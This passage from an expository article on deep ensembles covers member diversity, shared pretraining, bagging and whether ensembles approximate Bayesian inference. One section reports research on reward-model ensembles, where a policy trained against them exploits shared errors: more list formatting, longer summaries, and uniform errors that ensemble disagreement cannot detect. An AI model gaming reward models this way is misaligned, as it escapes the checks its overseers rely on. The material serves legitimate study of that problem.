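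They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows how far each method's predictions diverged from their average.

| Source of the predictions | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along a few main directions | 0.087 |
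| Gaussian with each weight separate | 0.034 |

The disagreement between independent runs was 2.5 times that of the next best method and 11 times that of the simplest Gaussian. Averaging nearly identical predictions does little to reduce overconfidence, so this gap may explain why dropout and many variational methods do worse than ensembles on unfamiliar data. These methods cover only the neighbourhood of one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise report that methods that reach several minima consistently give the best uncertainty estimates.

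Fort and colleagues also sampled around each member of an ensemble and averaged all the predictions. This improved the results further, although most of the benefit came from the separate training runs.

Even independent runs make many of the same mistakes. If two classifiers have accuracy $a$ on a problem with $C$ classes and their predictions are uncorrelated, a formula from the same paper gives the fraction of inputs on which they disagree:

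$$d = 2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first term covers inputs that only one network classifies correctly, and the second covers inputs on which the two networks make different errors. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, $d$ is 18.9%. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained networks of about that accuracy on CIFAR-10, and pairs of them disagreed on only 10.7% of test images.

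### Whether members need separate basins

A straight line between the weights of two trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and found that accuracy hardly changed while the predictions gradually did. A connected region of low loss can therefore contain very different functions. The common summary of their results, "different basins, different predictions", overstates the link between basins and predictions.

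Some researchers have also proposed that wide enough networks, trained independently, would all share one basin if their hidden units were suitably reordered. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tried this with ensembles of five networks and only partly succeeded. On CIFAR-100, averaging the weights of the original members lowered accuracy by about 68 percentage points, and averaging them after the best reordering still lowered it by 41. Whether or not reordering brings the members into one basin, the ensemble's predictions stay the same, because each member still computes the same function.

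Lion and colleagues then tested an ensemble whose members all stayed in one basin. They trained a single network for the early part of a run, then continued from that point five times, each with a different data order. On CIFAR-100, this ensemble reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary deep ensemble. The individual members were about equally accurate, at 73.5% and 73.4%, so averaging added about 2.4 points within one basin and 4.7 points across several.

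Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, closed most of that gap. Each member again started from the shared early network but now imitated a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble. Accuracy rose to 77.6%, and the members stayed in one basin. Lion and colleagues concluded that a single basin contains enough variety for a strong ensemble, although ordinary training does not produce it.

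The ensemble may have improved mainly because distillation made its members more accurate, rather than because they disagreed more usefully. Distillation raised the average member's accuracy from 73.5% to 75.3%, and averaging then added only 2.2 points, slightly less than before. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets with this type of network. However, when Lion and colleagues distilled an ordinary deep ensemble to control for the general benefits of distillation, its members improved by a similar amount but the ensemble improved by only 0.3 points. Under either explanation, a single basin can hold an accurate ensemble, but building this one first required several independently trained networks.

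### Starting weights, data order and resampled data

A random seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Summers and Dinneen tested these and other sources of randomness separately, training 100 networks for each while varying only that source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied and on 10.6% when only the data order did. Random cropping and flipping of the images gave 10.7%, and tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor's calculations gave 10.5%. Varying all the sources at once also gave 10.7%, so their effects were not additive.

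Summers and Dinneen attribute this disagreement to the instability of training. In one test they changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, the altered network was 41.3% accurate and the original 30.9%. Both finished at about 90% but made different errors. Across many runs, changes this small produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined. Any source of randomness that affects the weights at all will therefore tend to produce a similar amount of disagreement.

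Fort and colleagues found a less even split, with starting weights contributing more than data order. The effect of data order grew when training took bigger steps. The two studies used different networks and training settings, which may explain the difference. The split seldom matters in practice, since a new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order.

Bagging also makes members differ, but it did worse in the 2017 tests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that each bootstrap sample leaves out many examples. The sample is drawn with replacement, $N$ times from $N$ examples. Each draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/N$, so all $N$ draws miss it with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, for large $N$. Each bagged network therefore learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples.

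Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues had already measured the loss in accuracy in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015). Their bagged networks all started from the same weights, so only their training data differed. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ensembles of four networks on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Single network | Different starting weights | Bagging | Both |
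|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles that relied only on different starting weights were the most accurate in every comparison, and adding bagging always lowered their accuracy. In one case the bagged ensemble was less accurate than a single network trained on all the data. To check whether repeated examples caused the drop, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the full set, with no repeats. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the main problem was the missing examples.

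Bagging is still useful for models whose training has no randomness, such as a linear model fitted to its single best solution, because without resampling every member would be identical. Deep networks trained from different seeds already differ, so they have less to gain from bagging, and they usually benefit more from extra data.

### What "independent" means

The members of a deep ensemble are independent in the sense that, once the training data, architecture and training settings are fixed, each run depends only on its own seed. Their errors are still related, because a training set that is unrepresentative by chance can bias all their predictions in the same direction.

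Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write this as a simple model. If $f(x)$ is the true mean outcome, member $m$ predicts

$$\mu_m(x) = f(x) + \epsilon_{\text{data}}(x) + \epsilon_{\text{seed},m}(x)$$

The data error has no index $m$ because it is the same for every member. The seed error is drawn afresh for each one. If the two errors are independent with mean zero, the variance of the ensemble's average prediction is

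$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_*(x)\big) = \sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}(x)}{M}$$

Averaging divides only the second term by $M$. Suppose both variances are 1. A single network then has an error variance of 2, the average of five has 1.2, and the average of a hundred has 1.01. Adding more members can't bring it below 1. In this example, the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5 over repeated training sets, even though they are uncorrelated once the training set is fixed.

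The variance between members likewise estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ and contains no information about $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$. The model also assumes that neither error is systematic. An architecture that cannot represent the true function, or training labels that are consistently wrong, would add a further error that all members may share.

Bagging would make the data vary between members, but each member would see fewer distinct examples. Sluijterman and colleagues instead train the original members on the full training set. They save each network late in training, generate new outcomes from its predicted means and variances, and repeat only the last part of training on those outcomes. A network that restarts so late usually returns to the same minimum of the loss, slightly shifted by the new data, so the change in its predictions estimates the data error.

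### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network

Many networks now start from weights that are far from random. Developers pretrain a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pretraining usually takes far more computation than fine-tuning, so developers can save computation by fine-tuning one pretrained network several times to build an ensemble. The members then share any error left by pretraining, as well as those caused by the task data.

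*Monoculture Robust Learning* shows how this can raise the chance that all members fail together. Let $q_B$ be the probability that a member errs on some input after fine-tuning from the pretrained network $B$. For $M$ members that share $B$, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) compares the probability that all of them err with the corresponding probability for separately pretrained members:

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[q_B^M\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_B[q_B]\big)^M$$

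Suppose half of all pretraining runs lead to an error rate of 20% on this input and the other half to zero. Each member's average error rate is then 10%, whether or not the members share a pretrained network. The probability that three members all err is 0.001 if they are pretrained separately and 0.004 if they share a pretrained network. With five members, sharing makes it 16 times as likely that all of them err.

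Ensembles of image classifiers are somewhat less accurate when all their members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) pretrained five 50-layer networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for other tasks. Ensembles of five members that were pretrained separately were more accurate than ensembles of five that shared one pretrained network, by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and 1.3 to 2.4 on SUN-397, a set of photographs of places. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network ended in the same low-loss basin. The researchers tried to make them leave it by training longer or in larger steps, but the members then lost the benefits of pretraining and the ensembles got worse.

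Starting every network from the same pretrained weights can still be better than not pretraining at all. In *How and Why Does Deep Ensemble Coupled with Transfer Learning Increase Performance*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) classified brain scans of patients and healthy people. Fine-tuned networks stayed in one basin, while barriers separated those with random starting weights. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. For bipolar disorder, averaging 40 networks raised this by 3.9 points with random starting weights and 2.9 with pretraining, but the pretrained ensemble was still 2.5 points better. For schizophrenia the two were nearly equal. Petiton and colleagues see the fine-tuned networks' greater consistency as a sign of reliability, but it is ambiguous for uncertainty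 estimates because networks with a common origin can also be consistently wrong.

Language models show how quickly a shared history reduces disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained models to predict text one character at a time and split some runs into several branches partway through. Each branch saw the remaining text in a different order. They measured spread, the amount by which averaging the members' logits lowers their average NLL. If the branches share a fraction $s$ of their training, the share of spread lost relative to fully separate runs is roughly

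$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

By this formula, sharing the first tenth of training reduces the spread by about 31%, sharing half reduces it by 63%, and sharing nine tenths reduces it by 82%. The early part of training is therefore especially important for making members differ. The formula comes from one family of models with four branching points, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for tests in more varied settings.

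They also tested LoRA, a popular, lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices. After a shared run of 62.5% of full training, pairs of LoRA members had a quarter to a half of the spread of branches in which all weights could change. Combined with the loss from sharing, that leaves very roughly 8% to 15% of the spread between separate runs. Mühlematter and colleagues had reported favourable diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared them with networks that were also fine-tuned from a shared start.

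Some ensembles share even more, such as the ten reward models built on one frozen language model in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). A reward model predicts which of several answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to select answers or to train another language model. Each model had only 2,048 trainable weights of its own, so the ensemble took up 9.3 gigabytes instead of about 90. If those weights compute a linear function of the frozen model's features, as their number suggests, the usual preference loss has no separate minima, and different starting weights would matter only if training stopped early.

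Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one language model, giving each member a different bootstrap sample and different starting weights in the last layer. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement between members was only weakly correlated with model error. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because every member started from the same pretrained model, and they suggested pretraining several language models.

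In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran that test. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. For the largest models judging summaries of online posts, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time.

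Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to choose among summaries, and used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. Because the larger model was trained on the same preference data and might share the ensemble's errors, they also used a separate language model as judge. Its judgments also showed an advantage for different pretraining seeds on summaries. For answers in a dialogue, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but did not differ significantly from each other. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text a model was trained on, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of starting weights.

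Separate pretraining did not remove all shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model to produce answers that an ensemble with five pretraining seeds scored highly. The share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. In a similar test, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. In each case, all five members favoured the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the outputs far from the preference data, where every member extrapolated in the same mistaken way.

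*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the limit of using disagreement to detect errors by splitting the members' errors into a shared part and individual deviations from it. Disagreement depends only on the deviations. If five reward models overrate an answer by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, their average is 3 points too high, and the variance of 2 gives some warning. If all five overrate it by 3 points, the average is just as wrong but the variance is zero.

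## Whether a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian inference

A deep ensemble and a Bayesian model average both combine the predictions of several settings of a network's weights, but they differ in how much each setting counts. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Other researchers have since argued that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods designed for that purpose. McAfee and Barnes describe deep ensembles as "not Bayesian in the classical sense", but add that ensemble methods with stronger theoretical guarantees have not outperformed them.

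### Two ways of weighting the same solutions

The Bayesian average weights each solution by its posterior probability, whereas a deep ensemble counts its members equally, so a solution's weight is the share of training runs that reach it. That share depends on how the networks are initialized and on the shape of the loss landscape, and nothing in the procedure adjusts it to match the posterior. If the shares differ from the posterior probabilities, adding members generally makes the ensemble converge to something other than the Bayesian average.

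Suppose training always leads to one of two solutions, A and B. Random starts reach A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but the posterior probabilities are 30% and 70%. For some input, A predicts a probability of 0.9 and B predicts 0.2. The two averages are then

$$\text{ensemble: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76, \qquad \text{Bayesian: } 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

Adding members does not close this gap. An ensemble of five comes within 0.1 of the Bayesian average about 6% of the time, when most of its members happen to reach B. An ensemble of 50 comes that close less than one time in a million, because its prediction is almost always near 0.76.

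### The limit of an infinitely large ensemble

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this argument in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They model training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. They assume that the loss has countably many local minima, which can be listed as $v_1, v_2, \dots$. They also assume that the loss grows without bound as the weights do, which a penalty on large weights ensures, and that it satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, a technical condition.

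Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of the starting weights and $B_i$ the basin of the minimum $v_i$. Their Theorem 1 states that, as the training time $t$ goes to infinity, the weights of every member $m$ converge in distribution:

$$w_m(t) \;\to\; \sum_i Q_0(B_i)\, \delta_{v_i}$$

Here $\delta_{v_i}$ is a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on $v_i$. The probability that a member ends at a given minimum is the probability that its starting weights lay in that minimum's basin.

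In the proof, the loss never rises along a descent path but grows to infinity as the weights do, so the weights stay bounded. The Łojasiewicz inequality then guarantees that the path converges to a single point where the gradient is zero. Almost no starting points lead to a saddle, which is flat but not a minimum, so almost every path ends at a minimum. If the starting point is drawn from $Q_0$, the path therefore ends at the $i$-th minimum with probability $Q_0(B_i)$.

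As M grows, the ensemble's prediction tends to the sum on the left below. The Bayesian average, split up by basin, is the sum on the right:

$$\sum_i Q_0(B_i)\, p(y \mid x, v_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i P(B_i \mid D)\, \bar{p}_i(y \mid x)$$

where $P(B_i \mid D)$ is the posterior probability of the whole basin and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average prediction within it, weighted by the posterior. The ensemble therefore differs from the Bayesian average in two ways: it weights the basins differently, and it uses only the lowest point of each.

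Wild and colleagues give an example with a single weight, whose loss has a deep minimum of −4.375 at −2, a shallow minimum of −1 at 1, and a peak between them at 0. Starting weights drawn from a standard Gaussian are equally likely to fall on either side of the peak, so half the ensemble members end in each minimum. But if this loss is the NLL and the same Gaussian is the prior, about 87% of the posterior probability lies on the side of the deep minimum.

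Some of the assumptions fail in practice. Training takes finite steps on random batches, and the minima of a large network usually form continuous valleys, which contain uncountably many points. Wild and colleagues expect a similar result for valleys, but stress that the limit would still depend on the starting distribution. With random batches, the starting point alone no longer determines where a run ends, but each solution is still weighted by how often training reaches it.

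D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, pointed out that plain ensembles have no guarantee of converging to the posterior. An ensemble can find several different solutions without finding them in proportion to their posterior probability. Langevin sampling, which has such a guarantee, adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each training step that ordinary training omits.

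### How much the weights differ

Theorem 1 does not show how far basin probabilities are from posterior probabilities, but there is reason to expect large differences. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the probability of landing in a minimum when sampling from the posterior is proportional to the evidence for that minimum. The evidence is the likelihood times the prior, integrated over the region around the minimum, so it depends on how well the weights in that region fit the data and how much volume they occupy.

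With a large dataset, a small difference in fit changes the evidence greatly. If one solution's average loss on 50,000 training examples is lower by 0.001, its total log-likelihood is higher by 50, and its likelihood is larger by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The posterior then gives the other solution almost no weight unless it occupies a correspondingly larger volume of parameter space, even though random starts might reach both equally often.

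Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training produces a function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, and found a surprisingly close match. They used two-class tasks, such as recognising digits or judging film reviews, and treated two networks as the same function if they gave every test example the same label. For each task they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated each function's posterior probability, using the distribution of starting weights as the prior and replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide networks approach.

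The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training overwhelmingly found functions from the tiny fraction with high probability. Even within that fraction, a function's posterior probability was strongly correlated with the probability that training found it. Smaller differences between the two probabilities remained, and they changed with the training algorithm and batch size.

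These results weaken the claim that the weights must be far apart, but they do not show that ensembles are equivalent to Bayesian averages. In the example of A and B, the weights differ by factors of only 2.7 and 3.5. Such differences would be hard to see on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, yet they account for the gap between 0.76 and 0.41. The posterior was also unusual because it treated every function with no training errors as fitting equally well, whereas the usual likelihood is higher for functions that are more confident in the correct labels.

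### Selecting one model or combining several

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian for a different reason. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is true, and it spreads probability over several only because there is not yet enough data to identify the true one. They called this soft model selection. An ensemble performs model combination, in which the average may be better than any candidate. They therefore expected ensembles to have an advantage over Bayesian averaging when none of the candidates is true.

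Bayesian averaging and equal weighting can give very different forecasts when no candidate model is correct. Suppose a forecaster considers only two models of a fair coin, one in which it lands heads 90% of the time and one in which it does so 10% of the time. If the two models start out equally probable, then after 52 heads and 48 tails the odds in favour of the first are $9^{52-48}$, or 6,561 to 1. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is almost exactly 0.9. Weighting the two models equally gives 0.5, which is correct, and lowers the expected NLL from 1.20 to 0.69.

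Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accept the distinction but argue that deep ensembles are not model combination. The members share an architecture and are fitted to the same data, rather than being fixed candidates, and with enough data they should all arrive at the same answer, as the posterior does. In the coin example, members that could adjust their probability of heads would all learn 0.52. Wilson and Izmailov add that a modern network can represent so many functions that one of them is likely to be close to the truth, so concentrating on one is often desirable.

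This reply works if more data remove the differences between the solutions that training finds, which Theorem 1 does not guarantee. If a worse minimum remains as the dataset grows, random starts will continue to reach it while its posterior probability shrinks towards zero. With a limited dataset, averaging members that have learned different functions can also produce predictions that no single network of that size would make. Deep ensembles are therefore partly a form of model combination, although Wilson and Izmailov are right that they do not mix models the way the coin example does.

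### Covering several basins

Wilson and Izmailov judge a method by how closely its predictions approximate the Bayesian model average. This average is an integral, and they see the task as estimating it well from a few weight settings, since each setting adds computation. On this view, a method does not need to produce samples from the posterior.

The choice of parameter settings then depends on how much each one would add to the Bayesian average. Fort and colleagues found that predictions differ much more between separate training runs than around a single solution, where variational inference usually draws all its samples. Wilson and Izmailov therefore argue that a few solutions from different basins, even if weighted incorrectly, can approximate the average better than many samples that accurately represent a single basin.

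*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) explicitly approximates the posterior by an equally weighted set of point masses at its local maxima. The members must therefore maximise the posterior, not only the likelihood. McAfee and Barnes explain that adding the usual penalty on squared weights to the NLL achieves this, since the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

In the two-solution example, covering both solutions helps on average but not in every case. The ensemble's prediction is 0.35 from the Bayesian average. That is closer than a method that covers only A, which predicts 0.9 and is off by 0.49, but further than one that covers only B, which predicts 0.2 and is off by 0.21. Someone who trains one network and explores its basin can't choose which basin that is, so with the same random starts their average error would be $0.8 \times 0.49 + 0.2 \times 0.21 = 0.43$. A large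 ensemble can never do worse than this average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Wilson and Izmailov tested their claim on a small regression problem, where they could compute the Bayesian average almost exactly by combining 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method. Fifty independently trained networks gave error bars similar to HMC's in the gaps between clusters of training inputs, where variational inference was extremely overconfident. The ensemble approached the HMC result quickly as it gained members, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference.

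### A comparison with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison with a network of realistic size, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose shape depends on the posterior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. After enough repetitions, the accepted positions are samples from the posterior.

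Izmailov and colleagues ran their main test of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer network, using 40,960 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They ran three chains from different starting points on 512 specialised processors, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all the training images, so the experiment made more than 60 million passes. They intended HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

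They measured closeness to the reference in two ways. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method and HMC have the same most probable class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. For instance, the forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a total variation of 0.2.

The table gives results for ordinary test images and for CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at several levels of severity. The ensemble had 50 members. The two Langevin methods add noise to ordinary training and keep many of the weight settings reached along the way. The last row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined, to show how closely the reference chains agree with one another.

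| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Langevin, standard | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
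| Langevin, momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| One HMC chain | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 0.133 |

The ensemble was closer to the reference than variational inference on every measure, although only variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior. The ensemble was about as close as standard Langevin sampling, with slightly worse total variation in both tests and slightly better agreement on corrupted images. The best Langevin method was closer than both. If we take the HMC chains' total variation of 0.074 as the best achievable on ordinary images, the ensemble closed about 65% of the gap between a single network and the reference, and variational inference closed about 47%.

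Agreement with HMC on ordinary images is limited evidence that the ensemble approximates Bayesian inference. Accurate classifiers tend to agree because they are mostly right, and the methods rank in the same order on agreement as on accuracy. Agreement and accuracy are easier to tell apart on the corrupted images, where the ensemble was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than variational inference but agreed with HMC on 3.8 points more of the images.

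The reference itself may be imperfect, because no test can prove that a chain has found every important region of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them and found a good match for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights clearly followed different distributions in different chains. They also trained without random cropping or flipping to make the likelihood well defined, so all the methods were less accurate than they would be with normal training.

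*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) also used a network from this experiment. In that study, ensembles combined with dropout and similar techniques were closer to the posterior than plain ensembles in a number of settings.

### Why small ensembles hide the difference

If ensembles have the wrong limit, methods with the right one might predict better. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with two such methods. One adds Langevin noise to each member's training, and the other also makes the members repel each other. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest NLL on three, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two. The scores were poor compared with earlier results (the plain ensemble's NLL on the wine data was 14.65, against 0.94 in the 2017 experiments), so the comparison is weak evidence about well-tuned networks.

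They argue that this happens because practical ensembles have far fewer members than the loss landscape has minima. In a demonstration with one weight, they used the loss $-|\sin \theta|$ on an interval that contains 2,000 equally deep minima, and trained 20 members with each method from the same starting points. Sixteen of the 20 members were alone in their minimum. Repulsion therefore had little effect, and the noise only moved each member around near the bottom of its minimum. All three methods ended with almost the same set of weights.

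The guarantees for the noisy and repulsive methods assume infinitely long training, in which members could move between minima often enough for the share in each to match the posterior. In a deep network, members typically never leave the first minimum they reach, so these methods, like plain ensembles, weight solutions by how often random starts reach them. They probably did not obtain correct posterior weights, so their failure to beat plain ensembles does not show that such weights would be useless.

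### Whether a closer approximation predicts better

A better approximation to the posterior does not always yield better predictions, although people often call Bayesian methods "principled" and ensembles "ad hoc". The exact Bayesian average does have a strong justification. If the true model were drawn at random from the prior, no other forecast based on the same data would have a lower expected NLL. Suppose the posterior in the example of A and B is right, so that the outcome has a 41% chance given everything known. The Bayesian forecast of 0.41 then has an expected NLL of 0.68, and the ensemble's forecast of 0.76 has an expected NLL of 0.95. But if A is the true solution, the outcome has a 90% chance, and the expected NLLs are 0.86 for the Bayesian average and 0.39 for the ensemble.

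The justification therefore depends on the prior, and nobody has detailed beliefs about millions of individual network weights. Researchers usually choose a Gaussian because it is convenient, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that such priors can produce unreasonable uncertainty estimates. In the two-solution example, a prior that favoured A over B about nine times more strongly would change the posterior weights from 30% and 70% to 80% and 20%, which would make the ensemble's answer the Bayesian one.

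Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior had little effect on performance. On film reviews, three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and a wide range of Gaussian variances worked well on both images and text. They conclude that a network's architecture affects which functions are probable before seeing the data more than the prior distribution over its weights does. These tests used data from the same source as the training set, so they are weak evidence about whether the choice of prior matters on data from other sources.

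HMC, the closest available approximation to the posterior, did badly on corrupted images. Its accuracy was 70.9%, six points below the 50-member ensemble and no better than a single network. The Langevin methods that approximated the posterior more accurately than the standard version also lost more accuracy under corruption. On ordinary images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble. Its confidence was also somewhat better at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.881 against 0.853.

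This result surprised Izmailov and colleagues, since Bayesian methods are often recommended for such changes. The Bayesian justification does not cover them, because a posterior computed on clean images describes only which weights are probable given those images, and the model does not account for blur or noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had noted in 2017 that even exact Bayesian averaging offers no guarantee in this situation. Being close to the posterior did not ensure good calibration on ordinary images either. On CIFAR-10, ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated methods, while HMC tended to be underconfident.

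In practice, the choice is between an ensemble and a tractable approximation to the posterior, which may lose the advantages of the exact calculation. Variational inference is limited to simple distributions, and Wild and colleagues note that it may not find the best of them. Combining several approximate posteriors does not necessarily help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones generally did as well or better on data like the training set.

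### How much depends on the word "Bayesian"

Part of the dispute is about terminology. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov call an approach Bayesian if it averages over the weights instead of choosing one setting. They don't treat the prior or Bayes' rule as the defining feature. Deep ensembles easily meet that definition, and so does ordinary training, as a very crude approximation that replaces the posterior with a single point. Wild and colleagues reserve the word for procedures that aim at the posterior, and by that standard an ensemble is not "a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". These positions are compatible, because Wilson and Izmailov never claimed that ensembles sample from the posterior.

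Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ensembles compute an exact Bayesian average. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that learn the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. One version chooses the prior $\pi$ that maximises the marginal likelihood, the average probability that networks drawn from the prior give to the training data:

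$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\big[p(D \mid w)\big]$$

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the maximum likelihood. If any prior is allowed, the priors with the highest marginal likelihood therefore put all their probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. A deep ensemble whose $M$ members have all reached that maximum defines such a prior, with probability $1/M$ on each member. Since the members all have the same likelihood, the posterior equals the prior, and averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging under this prior.

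Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Theorem 1, because Wild and colleagues compare ensembles with the posterior for a prior fixed in advance. But the result depends on every member reaching the global maximum of the likelihood. A member that stopped early or ended in a poorer minimum would have a lower likelihood, and Bayes' rule would reduce its weight. In the earlier case of two solutions whose average losses differ by 0.001, the weight of the worse solution would fall almost to zero.

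The argument applies equally to a single network. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network has the same marginal likelihood as one that spreads it over five such networks, so the criterion does not favour training more than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by this measure, and that one could object that a prior equal to its own posterior trivialises Bayesian inference. Such a prior does not represent any uncertainty that existed before the data were observed. The result shows how flexible the label "Bayesian" is, but it does not explain why ensembles predict well.

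Whichever definition one prefers, plain ensembles do not in general converge to the Bayesian average for a prior chosen in advance. In the HMC experiment, they came closer to it than a standard variational method did, but not as close as the best Langevin method. It is harder to tell whether correcting the weights of the solutions would improve predictions, because HMC differs from an ensemble both in how it weights different regions and in how it samples within them. Either difference could explain HMC's better results on ordinary images and its worse results on corrupted ones.

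## Changes that bring ensembles closer to Bayesian inference

Several groups have modified ensemble training so that, under stated assumptions, each member is a sample from a posterior. Real networks violate these assumptions to different degrees, so experiments are needed to determine whether the modified ensembles predict better.

### Noisy targets and random priors

In a linear model with the usual penalty on large weights, the members of a plain ensemble all reach the same solution, even after only two or three observations, when the posterior is still wide.

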